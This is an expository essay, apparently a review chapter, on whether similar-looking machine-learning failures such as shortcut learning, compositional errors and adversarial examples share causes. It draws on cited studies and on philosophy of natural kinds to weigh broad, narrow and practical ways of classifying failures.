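Collections of failures are most likely to miss those that produce no visible sign. *MAESTRO* reports that groups of agents often finish a task wrongly without any error message. Researchers discovered the pneumonia classifier's dependence on the hospital by testing it on X-rays from elsewhere. In ordinary use, each mistake would have looked like a single wrong diagnosis, with nothing to show that the hospital had influenced it.

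## Do failures that look alike have the same cause, and does that make them a class?

People who sort failures usually start from what a model got wrong, but the same wrong output can have more than one cause. To find out whether similar failures share a cause, researchers have to examine how the model produced them, or change something and see which failures disappear.

### The same error for different reasons

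Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same questions in seven languages and compared the reasoning the models wrote out in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*. They scored each pair of responses from 0 to 1 by how much of the content of one response's steps also appeared in the other. Even when a model reached the right answer in both languages, the average score was only 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some of the difference is ordinary variation, since two English wordings of one question also led to different reasoning. But pairs of English responses scored 0.09 higher on average than pairs in different languages.

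A model's reasoning seemed to differ even more when it gave the same wrong answer in two languages. Sun and colleagues compared 225 pairs of responses that shared a wrong answer, one in English and the other in Chinese or Spanish, with 11,176 pairs that shared the right answer. The reasoning in a randomly chosen right pair was more alike than in a randomly chosen wrong pair about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, reasoning also varied more on hard questions, where shared errors are most common. Among questions of equal difficulty, the figure fell to about 54%, which is too close to 50% to show a difference. A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. The study therefore shows that one answer can come with quite different justifications, but not that shared errors had different internal causes.

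Comparing a model with aphasia patients gives better evidence. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes words hard to produce. A patient who sees a picture of a cat may say "dog", which is close in meaning, or "mat", which is close in sound. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They added random noise to its internal numbers and had it name pictures from a standard clinical test. The damaged model made every kind of error clinicians had recorded in patients, so the model and the patients would have looked alike if compared only by a list of error types.

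The researchers therefore checked whether the same pictures led to the same kinds of response in patients and the damaged model. They expected errors of meaning to match but some errors of sound not to, because people assemble a word from its sounds, a step that a stroke can damage and that the model lacks. Across 175 pictures and 88 patients, six of the eight response categories (including correct answers) matched, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and invented words unrelated to the right one (0.08). When a patient and the damaged model both produce "mat" for a picture of a cat, the causes are probably different.

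The six matches are weaker evidence of a shared cause, because some pictures may be hard for anyone to name and correlations of this size leave at least three quarters of the variation between pictures unexplained. Invented words that sound like the right one also matched, so the results do not divide neatly between meaning and sound, although Yang and colleagues had regarded their prediction for that category as ambiguous.

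### Different failures with one predictor

Failures that look different can also share a cause. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a shared cause for cases where a language model knows two things separately but cannot combine them. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions lie close together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

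Suppose the model detects a concept by measuring how far its internal activity points in that concept's direction. A second active concept at right angles does not affect the measurement. If the angle between them is 60°, the second concept adds half of its own strength (cos 60° = 0.5), and the model may misjudge the first. Lu and colleagues measure this interference as

interference = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

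where a₁ to aₙ are the directions of the concepts involved. For two directions, the score is 0 at right angles, 0.25 at 60° and 0.5 if they coincide.

The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the first, small networks turned commands built from words such as "jump" and "twice" into actions. In the other two, existing language models answered questions that combined two facts, and recalled facts in different languages. To predict whether a model could name the capital of Spain in Spanish, the researchers measured the fact using an English sentence and the language using other Spanish text. In all three tasks, combinations with higher interference failed more often.

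This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a resemblance between wrong answers, because the researchers could rank the combinations by risk before seeing the model's answers to them, although they used a 10% sample to choose which layer of the model to measure. But they measured the angles without changing them. Concepts with similar directions may also be similar in meaning or seldom occur together in the training text, and either could cause the failures.

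### Repair as a test

If several failures share a cause, a repair that removes the cause should help with all of them. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this with UrbanCars, a set of pictures containing two shortcuts. Each picture shows either an "urban" car, such as a sedan, or a "country" car, such as a truck. The shortcuts are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each of which matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

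The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type, compared with its accuracy on pictures like the training data. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups where the model does worst, so it needs each picture to be labeled with its group.

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
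| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one cue, it reduced the loss from that cue but more than doubled the loss from the other. Li and colleagues named this after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. With labels for both cues, Group DRO reduced all the losses. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines the results. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but developers must know which cues to alter.

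Methods that try to detect the shortcut automatically had the same problem. One method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to pictures that an early version of the network got wrong. When that version had seen the training data once, the final network lost 8.1 points when the background was misleading and 13.3 when an object was. When it had seen the data twice, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3. This happened because networks learned the background first and the object later, so the early mistakes reflected different cues at different times.

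The effect was weaker in ordinary photographs. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to treat it as a sign of a carton. Training on pictures with altered textures made a network rely less on texture but apparently more on the watermark. Adding the watermark to validation pictures raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points, compared with 30 after standard training. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference comes from three pictures.

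*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a repair can increase one kind of error even if the model does not start relying more on the remaining shortcut. In a simplified linear model, each cue adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the score for the right answer when it points the right way and subtracts the same amount when it misleads, where p is the probability that the cue is right in training. A background or object that is right 95% of the time counts for 2.9, and a car shape that is right 90% of the time counts for 2.2. The next table gives the total score when the shape points the right way. The model is right if the total is above zero.

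| Misleading cue | No repair | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Object | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

When only the object misleads, the background originally cancels it out and the shape determines the answer. Repairing the background removes that offset, so the model fails even though the object still counts for 2.9. But the lowest score in the table rises from −3.7 to −0.7. The UrbanCars results show the same pattern: each one-sided repair raised one loss and lowered the loss when both cues misled.

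Deep networks mostly behaved as this model predicts. Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds and added a watermark that usually matched the type of bird. Repairing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Repairing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, Alavi repaired four of eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead.

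Shortcuts may still be one type, even though repairing four did nothing for the rest. Training on varied backgrounds gives a network no information about watermarks, so nobody should expect it to stop the network relying on watermarks, even if the network learned both shortcuts for the same reason. Alavi's equation treats all shortcuts alike except for their strength. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit an unidentified one.

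A repair aimed at the learning process is a fairer test of whether the failures share a cause. One such repair is the penalty on large outputs in the UrbanCars table, which Pezeshki and colleagues designed to counter gradient starvation and which needs no information about the cues. It cut the loss from a misleading object by two thirds and the loss when both cues misled by almost half, but hardly changed the loss from the background. This suggests that gradient starvation contributes to some shortcut learning but does not explain all of it. The penalty made almost no difference on ImageNet, but the researchers retrained only the final layer there, so it could not have changed which features the network learned.

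### Boyd's account of kinds

A category is more than a convenient label if observing some members justifies conclusions about others. If one sample of water boils at a certain temperature, we can expect the same of other samples, but we can't predict the contents of a drawer of assorted objects by examining one of them. Philosophers call categories that support such predictions natural kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* describes the realist view that these categories support predictions because they reflect actual similarities in the world.

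Chemical elements have a single defining property, the number of protons in an atom, but few other categories do. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can instead be a "homeostatic property cluster", a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No member needs to have every property.

Model failures that look alike can have different causes, just as different diseases can produce the same symptoms. Influenza often brings fever, cough and aching muscles, but some patients lack one of these, and other infections cause them too. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* argues that a disease's mechanism explains why its symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course occur together. An antiviral drug for influenza will not cure someone who has the same cough for another reason.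 Likewise, a repair that corrects one model failure may not correct another that looks the same but has a different cause.

Shortcuts have some of the features of such a cluster. A typical one is quick to learn, scores well on same-distribution tests, fails when its cue changes, and can keep a network from learning something better. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation could explain why these properties go together. But there are exceptions. In the cow and camel example, the data were enough to produce the shortcut without any preference for simple rules. The complex watermarks in Marty and colleagues' experiments became attractive only when the network had more data.

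Philosophers dispute Boyd's account. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being such a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the account leaves out many categories that successful sciences use and includes others that those sciences reject. They want a theory of kinds that allows for the different aims of classification. Philosophers also disagree about how widely the account applies. Boyd (1991) notes that philosophers had come to treat almost every category as a natural kind unless it was clearly arbitrary, while Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes the cluster theory but resists applying the idea of natural kinds to human kinds. Failures raise a similar difficulty, because whether an output is a failure depends on what people wanted from the model.

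### Adversarial examples and artifacts

Adversarial examples illustrate that difficulty. In one well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A picture altered to fool one network often fooled others too, and even led them to the same wrong label, although researchers had first expected such attacks to exploit quirks of a single network (Buckner, 2020, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*).

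Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation for adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained new networks only on adversarial pictures, labelled with the wrong answers that the alterations were meant to produce. For example, a picture of a dog altered until a network called it a cat was labelled "cat". The new networks still did well on unaltered pictures, so the invisible patterns in the alterations must carry real information about cats. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns non-robust features because they predict the label well but tiny changes can destroy or reverse them.

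Non-robust features fit the usual description of a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed adversarial examples partly to shortcuts. But the link between cows and grass fails in any photograph of a cow on a beach, whereas a non-robust feature may hold in all natural photographs and fail only when someone tampers with the image. Training on more varied photographs could therefore weaken a network's reliance on grass but leave the non-robust features in place. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to overlapping storage, which Lu and colleagues also blame for failed combinations.

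Buckner argues that a useful feature can be an artifact rather than a real property of the things in the picture. Lens flare shows where the light in a photograph came from, but its shape and colour depend partly on the lens. He also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so during his stay they were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though they were not a feature of the forest.

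Whether something is an artifact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares as part of the scene he intended. A feature that people cannot see is not necessarily an artifact either. Some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that people cannot, and those contrasts may help explain how the birds choose mates.

Buckner proposes a classification of non-robust features that includes their causes, such as the design choices that produce each kind. He cites an early attempt that distinguishes groups of weak features that become useful when combined from mixtures of a useful feature and a useless one. He also proposes checking whether the same feature appears in networks built in different ways. This check can identify an artifact only if the networks differ in whatever produces it. Image networks with different architectures can make very similar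 errors, so agreement between them would not rule out an artifact of their shared training data.

His last proposal is intervention. Taking medicine for the migraine would change nothing in the forest, just as moving the metal marker on an X-ray would not change the patient's lungs. Moving the marker and watching the model's diagnosis is a different experiment, because it tests whether the marker affects the model's output, not whether it affects the disease. The marker shows that a feature can affect the output without affecting the disease.

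### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The others judged correlations by their practical effects or by what a model ought to use. The table shows how often each reason for calling a correlation spurious appeared and how it would apply to the X-ray marker. A paper could give more than one reason.

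| Why the correlation is spurious | Papers | The X-ray marker |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 44% | Other hospitals place it differently |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% | It is not part of the lungs |
| It causes harm | 28% | A patient may get the wrong diagnosis |
| A person would not use it | 18% | A radiologist would look at the lungs |
| It is not causal | 4% | Moving it does not cause or cure pneumonia |

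All five reasons apply to the marker, but in other cases only some of them do. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated. Lighting the beach with a lamp would not change the tide, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is still stable enough to help predict the tide. Relevance can also change with the task. In a picture of a man holding a fish, only the fish is relevant to the ImageNet task, although the man would be essential to a description of the scene.

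The most common reason is also incomplete unless researchers say which new data they mean. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold under every possible set of conditions, all correlations would be spurious. A hospital that will never use another scanner can accept a cue that a manufacturer selling to many hospitals cannot. The two would disagree about which failures belong to the class even if they agreed about how the model worked.

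### The circularity objection

Shortcuts are hard to use as an explanation for failures if they are defined by how they generalize. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that features are called spurious because their link with the label tends to change when the data change. Suppose a model fails on new data, and a researcher concludes that it must have used a shortcut. If "shortcut" means only a rule that does well on the original data and fails on new data, the conclusion repeats the observation. It could not be wrong, so it gives no reason to expect one failure to resemble another.

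Aphasia research has had the same problem. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers defined two stages of word production using error patterns that were also the main evidence that the stages are separate. For independent evidence, Yang and colleagues turned to a model that nobody had designed with those stages.

Researchers can get independent evidence of a shortcut by changing the suspected feature and watching the output. Li and colleagues suspected the carton watermark because it appeared in many training pictures, so they added a similar one to ImageNet's validation pictures. This test could have refuted the claim that the models treat a watermark as a sign of a carton. Instead, accuracy on cartons rose by about 27 points on average across the models they tested, while accuracy over all categories fell by about 11. The added characters differed from those in the training pictures,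 so the models were responding to the presence of a watermark rather than to particular words.

The experiment can also show when a shortcut does not explain a failure. Adding the watermark reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but the average probability of the answer "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the lost accuracy probably had another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object. For one version of CLIP, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so the carton shortcut explains almost none of its overall loss. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have seen the same kind of failure in both networks.

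Interventions can miss shortcuts when several point to the same answer. In Alavi's pictures with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely altered the network's answer, because the other seven still pointed to it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five training runs. A test that measured how far the network's score moved, even when the answer stayed the same, found all eight.

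An intervention alone also cannot show whether a feature is a shortcut or the right one. Alavi's method flagged the background and the watermark because replacing them changed the network's score, but it also flagged edits that replaced the bird itself with one of the other type. In a check of 50 such pictures, every edit had changed the correct answer, and the method then rejected this kind of edit. Somebody still has to decide what the correct answer should depend on, but they can do that without knowing whether the model fails on new data, so the explanation is no longer circular.

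This answers the objection for individual shortcuts, but it does not show that they form one class, since the experiment on cartons does not explain why another network relies on grass. To connect the two shortcuts, researchers would need to show that the same feature of training produced both and that changing it weakened both.

### Broad, narrow and practical classes

The best argument for treating shortcuts as one broad class is that it helps developers anticipate cues nobody has yet examined. If networks tend to prefer features that are easy to extract and often accompany the label, developers can look for such features in the training data and test them before release. Alavi's simple additive rule predicted how networks would respond to several quite different cues, from coloured borders to backgrounds. But developers cannot tell from the broad class which cue a particular network has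 learned, and reducing a network's reliance on one cue can raise its error rate where another cue is misleading.

Narrower classes support more precise predictions. The carton watermark worked with different characters, so what researchers learned from one watermark applied to others. Classes can also be narrower than they first appear. BERT's errors on swapped and passive sentences look alike, but only the errors on swapped sentences varied widely between training runs. But if researchers keep dividing classes this way, they may end up with a separate class for every cue and no basis for predicting the next one. To check whether they have divided too far, they can test whether a repair developed on some members of a class also works on members they set aside.

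A third approach groups failures by what people need to do about them, without claiming a common cause. This fits Ereshefsky and Reydon's view that classifications serve different aims, and it explains how two different lists of failure types could help a coding agent about equally. A hospital might sensibly put every sudden rise in false alarms into one category, because staff should check the alerts by hand in every case. The category would still be a poor guide to repair, because a rise caused by a new scanner needs a different fix from one caused by the disease becoming rarer.
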